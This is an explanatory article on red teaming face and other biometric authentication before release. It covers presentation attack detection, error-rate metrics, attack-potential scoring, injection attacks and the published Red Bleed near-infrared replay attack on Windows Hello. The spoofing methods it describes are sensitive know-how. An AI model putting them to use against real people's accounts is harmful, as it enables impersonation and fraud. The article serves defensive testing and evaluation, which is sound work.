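# Red teaming biometric authentication before release: scope, staffing and testing against presentation attacks

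## How anti-spoofing works and what a red team does

Biometric authentication confirms who a person is from a bodily or behavioural characteristic, usually the face, a fingerprint, the iris or the voice. People use it to unlock phones, open bank accounts from home and pass through border gates. Its weakness is that the characteristic is not secret. Photographs of most people's faces are online, and anyone can print one and hold it up to a camera.

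A presentation attack, or spoofing, is an attempt to deceive a biometric system by presenting a fake or altered characteristic to its sensor. The object the attacker presents, such as a print, a phone screen or a mask, is the presentation attack instrument (PAI). Instruments made by the same method that differ only in whose characteristic they copy belong to one PAI species. Presentation attack detection (PAD), also known as anti-spoofing or liveness detection, is the part of the system that distinguishes these objects from living people. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies authentication products, reproduces these definitions from international standards and notes that PAD cannot infer what the person at the sensor intends. PAD has only the recorded signal. A red team is a group, independent of the developers, that attacks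 the system as an adversary would to find out which fakes get through.

### From sensor to decision

Face ID unlocks an Apple phone when its owner glances at it. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the camera system projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face to create a depth map, and also captures an infrared image. A protected processor converts both into a mathematical representation and compares it with the enrolled one. Anti-spoofing neural networks guard against masks and other fakes, and another check determines whether the eyes are open and directed at the phone. After five failed matches, the phone requires the passcode.

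The steps generally run in the order sensor, presentation attack detection (PAD), matcher, decision, though some products order them differently and some run PAD at several points. The matcher determines whether the biometric characteristic belongs to the enrolled person.

Suppose a thief holds up a printed photograph of the owner. The sensor's depth map is flat. The infrared image may be nearly blank too, since Marcel (2025) notes in *Face Presentation Attack Detection* that prints in non-metallic ink should be barely visible in near-infrared light. A quality check may reject the image as unusable before PAD classifies it. If the image passes this check, PAD can classify it as an attack, and if PAD passes it, the matcher can still reject it for not looking enough like the owner.

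Depth information doesn't help detect a three-dimensional mask, because the mask has real depth, as Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*. The system has to rely on whatever it can measure about the mask's material, temperature or movement. If the mask passes those checks, the matcher should still reject it if it doesn't look much like the owner.

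A tester needs to know which of these stages stopped the fake. A photograph that failed because it was blurred is weak evidence that PAD works, since a thief with a better printer might succeed. A phone that shows only "try again" doesn't show which stage rejected the fake. ISO/IEC (2024), the Czech edition of the international standard for PAD testing, therefore separates three levels of test. In a PAD subsystem test, the tester can read the PAD result directly. In a data capture subsystem test, the tester may be unable to tell whether the liveness check or the quality check rejected the fake. A full-system test adds the matcher.

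None of this covers an attacker who bypasses the camera and feeds a stored or synthetic video into the software behind it. The FIDO Alliance calls this an injection attack, because nothing reaches the camera, and the defences against it are largely ordinary IT security measures.

### Impersonation and concealment

Some attackers, whom ISO/IEC calls impostors, want the system to take them for a particular person. In a 2019 case that Marcel cites, primary school children in China opened face-recognition lockers with a photograph of the locker's owner. Other attackers, called concealers, only want the system not to recognise them. Both have to get past PAD and the quality checks, but an impostor must also match the target, while a concealer must match nobody. A silicone mask that resembles no one in particular is therefore useless for unlocking a stranger's phone but may get its wearer past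 a watchlist.

Impersonation and concealment tests therefore need different set-ups. In a full-system impersonation test, the person presenting the fake must not be the enrolled user, because the system might match the real features underneath it. In a concealment test, that person must be enrolled, or there would be no identity to conceal. Impersonation is the attack that matters for face unlock, because a phone thief gains nothing by being unrecognisable.

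### What PAD looks for

Depth and infrared reflection are the cues that need special hardware. Depth rules out flat photographs and screens. Infrared helps because skin reflects it differently from paper, ink and many mask materials; Marcel gives about 850 to 950 nanometres as the better range for telling them apart. The hardware adds cost, and many systems, particularly those that run on the customer's own phone or laptop, have only an ordinary colour camera.

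With an ordinary camera, PAD can analyse texture. Printing a face and photographing the print degrades the fine detail, and software can learn to detect the difference, though Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues warn that it needs sharp, well-lit images. PAD can also analyse motion. Living people blink, and their heads move independently of the background, whereas in a video replayed on a screen, the face and background tend to move together. Because a video can show blinking, a system that resists photographs may not resist videos. A subtler sign of life is the pulse, which causes tiny periodic colour changes in the skin. Measuring it takes time because it requires a stretch of video.

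The remaining cue is the response to a challenge. The system prompts the user to turn their head or speak an unexpected phrase, or projects coloured light onto the face in a random order, and then checks for the right response. A recording made in advance is unlikely to contain it. However, genuine users have to cooperate and wait.

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) defines passive PAD as validating images or video the system has already acquired, and active PAD as requiring real-time interaction such as blinking or head movement. The difference affects testing as well as convenience, because a tester can run passive PAD over thousands of stored images in an afternoon, while active PAD generally needs somebody in front of the device for every attempt.

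In most recent systems, a neural network learns the cues from examples of live faces and attacks, rather than an engineer choosing each one. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues report that such networks score very well on the collection of images they trained on but usually do significantly worse on images from another source. A developer can therefore get excellent test results without knowing what the network relies on.

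### The error rates

Five rates describe how such a system fails. The first two concern PAD alone, and the other three concern the decision to accept or reject an identity.

| Rate | What the tester presents | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Attacks of one species | Attacks that PAD classifies as genuine ÷ all attacks of that species |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Genuine presentations | Genuine presentations that PAD classifies as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations |
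| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Impersonation attacks of one species | Attacks that the whole system accepts ÷ all attacks of that species |
| False accept rate (FAR) | Other people's own, unaltered characteristics | Transactions by non-matching people that end in acceptance ÷ all such transactions |
| False reject rate (FRR) | The enrolled person's own characteristic | Genuine transactions that end in rejection ÷ all genuine transactions |

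ISO/IEC defines APCER and BPCER, and FIDO Alliance gives the formulas for the other three. In the standard's notation, APCER = 1 − (1/N) Σ Resᵢ, where N is the number of attacks of the species and Resᵢ is 1 if PAD catches attack i and 0 if it doesn't. BPCER = (1/N) Σ Resᵢ, where the sum runs over genuine presentations and each 1 is a genuine presentation wrongly classified as an attack. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* calls IAPAR the spoof acceptance rate (SAR), and its counting rules differ slightly from FIDO Alliance's. If the system acquires no usable sample from an attack, FIDO Alliance counts the attack as a non-error, while Android leaves it out of the total, which can raise the rate but not lower it.

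In an invented example, a tester presents printed photographs of enrolled users 200 times. PAD classifies 20 as genuine, so APCER for prints is 10%. The matcher accepts 18 of those 20, so IAPAR for prints is 18/200, or 9%. The tester then presents masks 100 times. PAD passes 40 and the matcher accepts 25 of them, so APCER for masks is 40% and IAPAR is 25%. Enrolled users make 500 genuine presentations and PAD wrongly stops 10, so BPCER is 2%. The tester also compares a million pairs of strangers and the matcher accepts one pair, so FAR is one in a million.

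Pooling the prints and masks would give an APCER of 60/300, or 20%, which is not the rate for either. ISO/IEC instead recommends using the rate of the most successful species within a given attack potential (a rating of the effort an attack requires), reasoning that an attacker will use the best instrument within their means. Under that rule, the invented system has an APCER of 40%.

All of these rates also depend on the operating point, which is the set of decision thresholds the system uses. In an illustrative example from the standard, a very strict matching threshold gives an IAPAR of 0% but rejects 65% of genuine users, while a looser one rejects only 1% of genuine users but accepts 41% of attacks. An IAPAR means little without the false reject rate, because a system that rejects everyone also has an IAPAR of 0%.

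### Why one in a million is the wrong number

Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at less than 1 in 1,000,000. The chance is higher for twins, for siblings who look alike and for children under 13. Apple's figure is a false accept rate, and it is a good measure of the risk that a stranger could unlock the phone by picking it up and looking at it.

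To measure FAR, testers compare each person's stored reference with samples from other people who are making no effort to look like them, whereas a deliberate attacker presents a copy of the owner's face. The probability that a system accepts a copy of the right face can't be calculated from the probability that it accepts a random face. The FIDO Alliance states that FAR gives no information about a dedicated attack. Mohan (2018), in *Better Biometrics in Android P*, gave the same reason for Google's decision to add measures that account for an active attacker.

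If anything, a better matcher accepts more presentation attacks. In Marcel, five face recognition systems running without PAD accepted between 87.8% and 99.9% of them. The matchers were working as intended, since a photograph of the enrolled person does show that person. For a test to be valid, Android requires that the attack instrument be able to pass with PAD switched off. The protection has to come from PAD. In another comparison in Marcel, four matchers accepted 88.5% to 95% of attacks on their own, and combining their scores with PAD scores reduced this to about 2.6% to 5.7%.

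A limit on attempts doesn't make the one-in-a-million figure hold for masks either. In the invented example, five tries by a stranger succeed about five times in a million, while five tries with a mask succeed about 76% of the time if the tries are independent. The mask tries probably aren't independent, because a mask that fails once may well fail again for the same reason, but the chance of success is still at least the single-try figure of one in four.

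### Where red teaming came from

The CyberWire's *First principles red team blue team operations*, a trade-press history, traces the team colours to Kriegsspiel, an 1820s war game in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian army and red for its enemy. WTOP's *America 250 red teaming* (2026), citing the World Economic Forum, credits the US military with popularising red teaming during the Cold War.

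One Cold War programme is better documented. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review for the US Secretary of Defense, describes a Navy team that began work in the early 1970s, looking for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit to threaten American missile submarines. The team had access to the details of the submarine programme, was free to criticise it, and could go directly to a senior official outside the programme's management. It reasoned from physics and operational reality more than from guesses about Soviet culture. That makes it a closer ancestor of biometric red teaming than most war games, since whether a mask gets past an infrared sensor depends mainly on physics.

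The Defense Science Board used the term "red team" broadly, to include devil's advocates and advisory panels. Security engineers use it more narrowly. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's security. Its purpose is to show the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team. The University at Albany's glossary (2019) adds that red teaming measures its outputs and uses them to improve defences. NIST's definition does not mention independence, but the board lists the loss of it among the typical causes of failure.

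### How it differs from other tests

Developers constantly test their own PAD, and they should, but they tend to test it on the kinds of attack they built it for, and sometimes on the same images they trained it on. Howard and colleagues point out that developers can train on the public collections of attack images, and that good results on those collections are then weak evidence of how the PAD will perform on unseen data.

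A penetration test is more like biometric red teaming. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* defines it as testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Testers typically exploit flaws such as misconfigured settings and unchecked input, often several in combination. On a phone, they might check whether malicious software could read the stored face data or inject an image. A biometric red team instead tries to make PAD and the matcher reach the wrong decision. An attack on a misconfigured server usually works every time, while a mask may work on three tries out of ten, so the red team has to measure how often an attack succeeds as well as show that it can.

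A conformance test has a fixed protocol and a pass mark. For FIDO Alliance certification, an accredited laboratory tests six species from Level A and eight from Level B, the lower two of three levels of difficulty. The vendor sets the operating point, which nobody may change during the test. At the stricter grades for device authenticators, IAPAR must be no higher than 7% for each species. The fixed protocol and pass mark let buyers compare products on equal terms, which a red team's findings rarely do. But the laboratory only has to measure the selected species and does not have to look for better attacks.

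ISO/IEC describes how PAD is evaluated under Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. A system first has to pass a functional test, which may use a standard toolbox of fakes. Evaluators then try to get around PAD by any means within an agreed attack potential. A system that does well on the toolbox still fails if they find a single "golden fake" that works repeatedly. Looking for the golden fake is the part of the evaluation that most resembles red teaming. ISO/IEC (2023) places overall vulnerability assessment outside the scope of the PAD testing standard, so a test report can fully conform to that standard even if nobody looked for a golden fake.

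## Choosing which attacks to test

A red team can't try every fake. *Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023), the standard for testing PAD, notes that the age, thickness or moisture of a fake fingerprint can change the PAD result, so current materials alone yield tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint. Testers also can't assume that the error rates for one set of fakes hold for another.

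The standard illustrates the problem with two systems and ten species. One system detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The other detects 85% of attacks from each species. An attacker who learns about the tenth species can beat the 90% system every time. If the testers had left that species out, the same system would have scored 100% and looked like the obvious choice.

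### Who would attack, and with what

The choice of attacks should start with what the system protects, because that determines how much trouble an attacker will go to. A phone lock protects messages and saved passwords. A bank's app protects money and, if the bank opens accounts remotely, must also keep out people posing as new customers. Supervision also matters. *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* (Tekampe, Merle and colleagues, 2014) contrasts airport gates, where supervision makes a presentation attack difficult, with unsupervised portable devices.

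The team then lists the likely attackers and what each can obtain. Almost anyone can find a photograph of the owner. A thief who has the phone probably also has the owner's latent fingerprints on the glass. Someone who lives with the owner can record good video and try again later. A fraud group can buy the same model of phone and practise on it for months before attacking a victim's account.

The number of tries an attacker gets and what happens after a rejection matter as much as the quality of the fake. The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to report what the product does once a user has failed every attempt, such as asking for a PIN or imposing a 30-second wait. In a hypothetical example, a fake has a 1% chance of working on each independent try. If the phone demands a passcode after five failures, the attacker has about a 5% chance of getting in with the fake. If the phone only imposes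 a 30-second wait after each failure, the attacker gets up to 120 tries in an hour and has about a 70% chance. Requiring a passcode doesn't fully protect the phone, because an attacker who has watched the owner type it doesn't need a fake.

The tests should also cover enrolment. According to ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), presentation attacks can happen at enrolment as well as at verification. If someone enrols while wearing a mask, anyone with that mask may be able to use the account. Remote account opening also attracts people who want to hide their identity, such as a customer barred by the bank who wants to return under another name. Under *European requirements for biometric products* (2023), a working draft from the European standards body CEN, the intended application determines whether evaluators test impersonation, concealment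 or both.

The table shows a possible result for an invented banking app that uses the phone's ordinary camera and also opens accounts remotely.

| Attacker | What they can obtain | Tries | Attacks to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone thief | The phone, photographs from social media | Five, then a passcode | Printed photographs, photographs on a screen, cheap animations of one photograph |
| Flatmate | Good video, the phone while its owner sleeps | Five at a time, over months | Replayed video, paper masks, the sleeping owner's own face |
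| Fraud group | Stolen identity photographs and video, its own phones and copies of the app | Unlimited practice, many target accounts | Custom masks, sophisticated deepfakes, injection attacks, attacks at enrolment |

The team should also write down which attacks it left out and why. Suppose this bank leaves out custom masks because the app caps transfers at a small sum. If the bank later raises the cap, that reason no longer holds, and somebody needs to know that the decision to leave out masks depended on the cap.

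### Scoring the effort

*Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2021) gives a widely applicable way to score attack potential using six factors. BIO-iTC, a group of industry, government and laboratory specialists, wrote these rules for Common Criteria evaluations of biometric device unlocking.

Elapsed time is how long the attacker needs, from under a day to over a month. Expertise ranges from a layman, who can follow published instructions, to a proficient attacker, who can adapt a known method, to an expert, who can invent one. Some attacks need several experts from different fields. Knowledge of the system is what the attacker must know about the product, from information on the manufacturer's website to details known only to a few of its engineers.

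Access to the system includes both buying a copy to practise on and reaching the real target, where guards or a limit on attempts may stop the attacker. Access to the biometric characteristic depends on the person the attacker wants to impersonate. An attacker can copy a face photograph without that person noticing, but needs a moment near them to capture an infrared image of an iris and their full cooperation for a detailed 3D face scan. Equipment ranges from ordinary shop goods to custom-built laboratory machinery.

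BIO-iTC scores most of these factors twice, once for identification (devising the attack and showing that it succeeds against the product) and once for exploitation (repeating it against a real target using the instructions). The difference in effort can be large. An expert might spend weeks finding a material that PAD classifies as skin, then write a page of instructions that a layman can follow in an afternoon. An older Common Criteria table, which NIST reproduces, rates both phases together, even though repeating an attack takes less effort, according to the accompanying text.

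In the newer table, every factor that appears in both phases carries twice as many points for exploitation as for identification. That makes sense, because an attack that needs an expert every time it is used is less likely to spread. Knowledge of the system counts only in identification, since the instructions for the attack already contain it. Access to the biometric characteristic counts only in exploitation.

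Here are the scores for a printed photograph and a custom silicone mask. The point values come from BIO-iTC, but the ratings of the two attacks are invented for illustration.

| Factor | Photograph, identification | Photograph, exploitation | Mask, identification | Mask, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a week: 2 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Layman: 0 | Expert: 4 | Proficient: 4 |
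| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Not scored | Public: 0 | Not scored |
| Access to the system | Easy: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| Access to the characteristic | Not scored | Without notice: 0 | Not scored | Cooperative: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 2 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 0 | 4 | 7 | 18 |

BIO-iTC fixes the two access-to-system ratings for device unlocking. It rates access as easy in the identification phase because anyone can buy the device, and moderate in the exploitation phase because the device limits failed attempts.

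The photograph scores 4 and the mask 25. A score below 10 means an attacker needs only Basic attack potential, 10 to 19 means Enhanced-Basic, 20 to 29 Moderate, 30 to 39 High, and 40 or more Beyond-High. A system that accepts the photograph gets no resistance rating. If the mask were the easiest attack that worked, the system would be rated resistant to Enhanced-Basic attackers.

These totals depend on the tester's assumptions. If the mask-maker can work from photographs that the victim never knew about, the mask's score drops to 21. If the attacker also buys the finished mask from a workshop and needs no skill to wear it, the score drops to 17, one band lower. Reasonable testers could easily disagree about either point, so the reasons for each rating are worth recording along with the total. The score also leaves out how often the attack works and how much it would earn. It's useful for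 ordering the list, but a team protecting large bank accounts may have good reason to test a mask that scores 25.

Under this scoring, some evaluations cover only a narrow range of attacks. BIO-iTC's own evaluation looks for attacks in the Basic band, and the limit on failed attempts alone adds 4 points to an attack's score. An attack that also takes a proficient person to find (2 points) and to repeat (4 points) scores 10, which puts it out of scope.

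### Levels A, B and C, and iBeta's numbers

The FIDO Alliance uses a simpler version of the same factors to sort attacks into three levels. It leaves out knowledge of the product and access to it because they vary little among the devices it certifies, and it does not score identification and exploitation separately.

| Level | Effort | Face | Fingerprint | Iris | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
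| A | Under a day, layman, standard equipment | Photograph on paper or a screen | Printed fingerprint image | Photograph on paper or a screen | Replayed recording |
| B | Under a week, proficient, some specialised equipment | Replayed video, paper mask | Fake fingerprint in a soft material | Video, print combined with a contact lens | Recording of the exact passphrase, mimicry |
| C | Over a week, expert, specialised or bespoke equipment | Silicone or theatrical mask, 3D-printed face | 3D-printed fake | Patterned contact lens or prosthetic eye | Sophisticated synthetic voice |

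One demanding factor is enough to move an attack up a level. Playing a video takes no more skill than displaying a photograph, but video of the target is harder to get, so replayed video is Level B.

The levels also shift as tools improve, and the FIDO Alliance expects to revise them. Deepfakes already appear at all three. A video animated from one photograph with a cheap tool is Level A, one made from several images or video frames with a cheap tool is Level B, and one made with more sophisticated tools is Level C. The voice column looks due for revision, given how easy voice cloning has become. A team that uses the table should check each entry against what an attacker can buy this year.

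Many vendors advertise a numbered level instead. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), a guide from a commercial testing laboratory, describes a Level 1 test with six species, each costing at most $30 in materials, and a Level 2 test with five species at up to $300 each. These levels are iBeta's own, although the guide attributes them to ISO 30107. ISO/IEC 30107-3 has no such levels and sets no pass mark, and the guide says elsewhere that the standard contains no limit that would amount to certification.

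Numbered levels don't correspond exactly to FIDO Alliance's lettered levels either. iBeta likens its Level 2 to FIDO Alliance's Level B and gives latex masks as an example, whereas FIDO Alliance puts silicone and theatrical masks at Level C. A buyer who hears that a product "passed Level 2" should ask which laboratory tested it and with which species of attack instrument.

### What conformance tests leave for the red team

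ISO/IEC 30107-3 excludes overall vulnerability assessment and every attack away from the capture device. The broader standard on security evaluation of biometric systems (ISO/IEC, 2025) still leaves out requirements on databases and communication channels. A bank could not learn from either standard whether a caller can persuade its help desk to enrol a new face on somebody else's account. Either the red team or a colleague in ordinary security testing has to check that.

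FIDO Alliance's PAD protocol concentrates on attacks that need minimal expertise. The laboratory must give the vendor its recipes, procedures and materials well in advance, which makes the test easier to repeat and to defend in a dispute but also lets the vendor tune PAD to the recipes. The laboratory must tailor four of the eight Level B species to the product's technology, which helps, but the vendor still sees those recipes beforehand. A red team should keep its recipes from the developers until it has finished testing.

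BIO-iTC's evaluators have somewhat more freedom. After the standard toolbox test, they return to the most successful fakes and try to improve them or present them better, at similar cost and within similar time. The toolbox test and this search should together take no more than a week. Evaluators can't use a new species of fake until BIO-iTC approves it and publishes an updated toolbox. This keeps results comparable between laboratories, but it leaves out new species that a determined attacker would go on to try.

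Some attacks that use natural characteristics also go untested. The FIDO Alliance doesn't test identical twins, and BIO-iTC limits its PAD tests to artificial instruments, which excludes the hypothetical flatmate who holds a phone up to its sleeping owner. Whether that attack works depends on checks such as whether the eyes are open, and the red team can test it in a few minutes with a willing volunteer.

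A conformance report is still useful for planning. If it lists the species tested and the results, the red team can repeat a few of the tests to confirm that its own set-up works, then spend most of its time on species the laboratory didn't try.

### Whether to include injection attacks

Injection attacks belong in scope when the attacker controls the capture device, as in remote account opening on a customer's own phone or laptop. They matter less for a supervised gate with a sealed camera, although data still travels from the gate to other systems. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026), Chris Allgrove of the testing company Ingenium Biometric Laboratories says attackers can inject data anywhere between the sensor and the matcher, whether before, inside or after the app.

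Allgrove argues for taking injection attacks seriously mainly because they scale. Getting started may be slightly harder than holding up a mask, but an attacker who has a working method can repeat it against many accounts. Ingenium sells injection tests, so it benefits from concern about these attacks. The argument still seems right, because somebody has to present a mask every time it is used.

An injection test has to show whether false data can get into the system and, if it can, whether the system detects that the data is false. Blocking a virtual camera is evidence that the system can keep false data out, but not that PAD can recognise a deepfake. The team should therefore record the injection method and the injected material separately, and leave injection results out of the APCER and IAPAR figures, which cover only presentations to the sensor.

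CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the European specification CEN/TS 18099, sets out how to test for injection attacks. The tests include genuine users, so a system can't pass by blocking everyone. The specification excludes presentation attacks, such as masks, and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms. A vendor that has passed only this test or holds only a PAD certificate therefore has no evidence about the other type of attack.

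Laboratories weight the attacks by factors such as time and expertise, much as in attack potential scoring. According to Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), iBeta calls the specification's "Substantial" grade Level 2 and its "High" grade Level 3, and a High test includes the easier attacks. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that Ingenium calls the High grade Level 2, so quoting the grade's name is safer than quoting its number.

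BixeLab's *Letter of Confirmation* (2025) gives an idea of the scale of such tests. It summarises an evaluation of mobile and web software from FaceTec, a face-verification company. The laboratory tried virtual cameras, tampered phones, emulators and altered data requests, using selfies, passport-style images, morphed faces and deepfake videos. All 48 injection attempts failed. PAD misclassified one of 50 genuine presentations, and that user passed on a retry. This is a good result, but with so many methods and materials, each was tested only a few times. BixeLab limits the result to the stated versions and methods, and notes that its US accreditation programme doesn't cover CEN/TS 18099.

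Standards for injection testing are still changing. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* (July 2026) describes CEN/TS 18099 as the only formal specification in operation for proving resistance to injection. It also reports that ETSI EN 119 461, a European standard for checking identity, already requires documented injection testing. The planned international successor to CEN/TS 18099 is ISO/IEC 25456. Its first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, dates from April 2025, and ISO/IEC still listed the project as a working draft in June 2026. iBeta expects publication in 2027, while Allgrove said in February 2026 that a mature standard was almost two years away.

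European product requirements may eventually combine presentation and injection testing. CEN's 2023 draft puts both in the same phase of evaluation, and the part of CEN's *Requirements for biometric products* (2026) on faces reached final draft in January 2026. The FIDO Alliance's January 2025 requirements place injection outside PAD testing, but *Fraud, evolved* reports that the organisation has since added injection requirements to its component certification. The date and version on a certificate therefore matter when a team decides what it still has to test.

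### Red Bleed and the screen nobody sold

Excluding an attack because it seems impossible is reasonable only if somebody has checked. *Red Bleed* (Hu, Wang and Chang, 2025) showed that video replay can work against face recognition systems with near-infrared cameras, using a screen built for less than $400 that displays near-infrared video. Many face recognition systems use these cameras, and their designers had generally assumed that replay couldn't work because no commercial screen could display near-infrared video.

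Researchers tested a replay attack on Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, with camera modules from Dell, HP and Lenovo. Twenty-two volunteers enrolled, and the researchers played back near-infrared video of each volunteer's face. The attack had a 100% success rate against Windows Hello's default setting, which relies on the infrared camera alone.

Near-infrared video of a particular person is hard to obtain, so the researchers also trained a generative model to produce it from ordinary video. They made 20 attempts per volunteer on the HP module. When the training data included nine matched pairs of ordinary and infrared images of the target, 97.73% of attempts succeeded. With one pair, 61.25% succeeded. All the failures in the nine-pair test came from one volunteer, a white American, for whom 10 of the 20 attempts failed. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model did worse on this face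 because almost everyone in its main training set was from Asia.

The attack requires the victim's computer and at least one infrared image of the victim. It failed when the researchers turned on Windows Hello's enhanced anti-spoofing, which also uses the colour camera. That setting makes sign-in slower and less reliable in dim light, which may lead some users to leave it off. Hu and colleagues expect systems that measure depth, such as Face ID, to resist the attack.

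The designers' mistake was to treat the lack of near-infrared screens on the market as a security property. Such screens were physically possible, but companies had no reason to sell them. A red team could easily make the same mistake. The FIDO Alliance notes that showing a face on a mobile device "may not be feasible" against near-infrared cameras for most makes and models. That is fair for phones and tablets, but a hurried reader could take it as a reason to skip video replay tests altogether.

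Testing with an ordinary phone screen could even seem to confirm the mistake. If a system doesn't respond at all to a certain material, the FIDO Alliance lets the laboratory end the test early and record an IAPAR of 0%. A screen that looks blank in infrared could therefore give the system a perfect score, but that result wouldn't apply to screens that show an image in infrared.

For each attack it excludes, the team should write down what would have to change for the attack to work. If the reason for excluding it is that nobody sells the equipment, the team should ask an optical engineer to spend a few days on the problem. A physical limit, such as a depth sensor's ability to reject a flat screen, is a better reason, but it is still worth an afternoon's test. The team should also review its effort scores when somebody publishes a method. After Microsoft released a fix, Hu and colleagues published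 their hardware design and code, so the next attacker can skip most of the identification work.

### Rules of engagement

Before testing begins, the red team and the product's owner should agree in writing on what the team may do. The agreement should name the exact target, including the device, sensor, software, PAD model, settings and operating point. Red Bleed succeeded or failed depending on a single setting, so naming only "Windows Hello" would be too vague. If a product changes its settings in the dark or in noisy places, the FIDO Alliance requires a test of each configuration, and a red team should test each one too. Developers shouldn't update the target during the test without telling the team, or nobody will know which version the results describe.

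Whether to give the red team access to the model's internals is a harder choice. BIO-iTC's evaluators work without a description of how PAD operates, much as an outsider would. But an outsider may have months to experiment, while the red team may have only weeks. Giving the team PAD scores, design documents or the model itself partly makes up for the shorter time, but the team may then find attacks that depend on information no outsider could get. To identify these, it can repeat each successful attack on an ordinary retail unit and record what knowledge the attack required. In BIO-iTC's table, that knowledge can add as many as 8 points.

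Every realistic fake copies a real person, so the team needs that person's consent. Hu and colleagues explained the risks to their volunteers, obtained written consent, and deleted each enrolment in the volunteer's presence immediately after the test. They made public images of only one volunteer, who had explicitly agreed. Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, so it's better if someone outside their management chain asks. The consent form should cover scans, generated videos and finished instruments as well as the original photographs, because a person can't replace their face after a leak. The FIDO Alliance bars laboratories from identifying participants in their reports and requires the detailed test log to stay with the laboratory.

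A mask that works can unlock its subject's phone and perhaps their bank account. The team should number its instruments, lock them away, record who takes them out, and use test accounts wherever possible. It will probably want to keep the successful instruments until the developers have a fix to test, so the consent form should set a destruction date that leaves time for a retest rather than promise to destroy everything immediately.

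The agreement also has to specify who will be told about a successful attack, and when. Hu and colleagues told Microsoft, HP, Dell and Lenovo on 25 September 2024, as soon as they had confirmed their attack. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in January 2025 and planned a fix for June, but released it on 8 April. The researchers held back their work until then. An internal team testing an unreleased product has fewer people to tell, unless the fault is in a camera module or PAD component that other companies already sell. In that case, the contract should let the team warn the supplier without first negotiating permission.

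Publication can wait until the vulnerability is fixed, and the published report can leave out some details. The Czech edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 allows summary reports for general readers to redact or generalise sensitive details, such as how the testers formulated an attack instrument species or where a particular system is vulnerable. The developers need the full report because they have to reproduce an attack before they can fix the vulnerability.

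## Who should be on the red team, and when to enlarge it

The same kind of attack can fail when one person tries it and succeed when another does, so a red team's results depend on who carries out the attacks as well as which attacks it chose.

Make-up is the best-documented example. In *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited*, Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues (2021) tested whether skilled make-up artists could pass for somebody else. They collected high-quality online pictures of 54 impersonations, in which artists had made themselves up as a particular person, along with a picture of each target. They then ran the pictures through two face matchers, the open-source ArcFace and a commercial product.

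The researchers set each matcher's threshold by its false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. At a rate of 0.1%, which the European border agency Frontex recommends for several uses, both matchers accepted about 69% of the impersonations. In tests on earlier collections of make-up images, reported success rates were about 8% and up to 20% at the same setting. At the strictest setting, 0.001%, ArcFace still accepted about 10% and the commercial matcher about 20%.

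Without make-up, the artists scored no higher for similarity to their targets than strangers normally do. Some successfully impersonated a person of the other sex or of a very different age. Drozdowski and colleagues conclude that skill matters much more than initial resemblance.

The comparison with the earlier figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody gave the same targets to a skilled artist and a beginner. The researchers also hand-picked sharp, well-posed frames, and artists tend to post their successes. The collection has only seven pictures of the impersonators without make-up, so a handful of people probably produced all 54 attacks. Skill still seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap between 20% and 69%, but nobody knows how much of the gap it explains.

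The researchers tested only matchers, and PAD might have caught many of these attacks. Make-up is hard for PAD to detect, though, because the face underneath is live, has real depth and can blink when asked. Work on make-up detectors continues, for example in *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (2026).

### What each role can find

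A red team needs a mix of skills, because even excellent make-up artists would miss a lot on their own. The table lists the main roles and what the team would probably overlook without each one.

| Role | What they can find |
|---|---|
| Instrument makers and make-up artists | Attacks that work only with a very good copy, or after many small adjustments |
| Optics and sensor engineers | Attacks that look useless to the naked eye but work at the sensor's wavelength |
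| Machine-learning engineers | Kinds of fake that the developers left out of PAD's training data |
| Security testers | Ways in through enrolment, the passcode, software updates or the help desk |
| Test operators | Successes and failures that come from the angle, the distance or a faulty enrolment |
| Statisticians | Conclusions that rest on too few people or too few tries |
| People to impersonate | Faces, voices or fingers that the system protects less well than others |

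Few companies can put that many specialists on one project, but one person can often fill two or three of the roles. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes choosing testers according to the threats that matter for each product. The same approach works for biometrics. The invented banking app's red team would need a mask-maker to imitate the fraud group, but not if the app only had to withstand a phone thief.

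Optical engineers are easy to leave out of a red team because their attacks are hard for others to imagine. Hu and colleagues, for example, used a near-infrared screen against Windows Hello. A make-up artist would have had no reason to build one, since near-infrared images are invisible to the naked eye.

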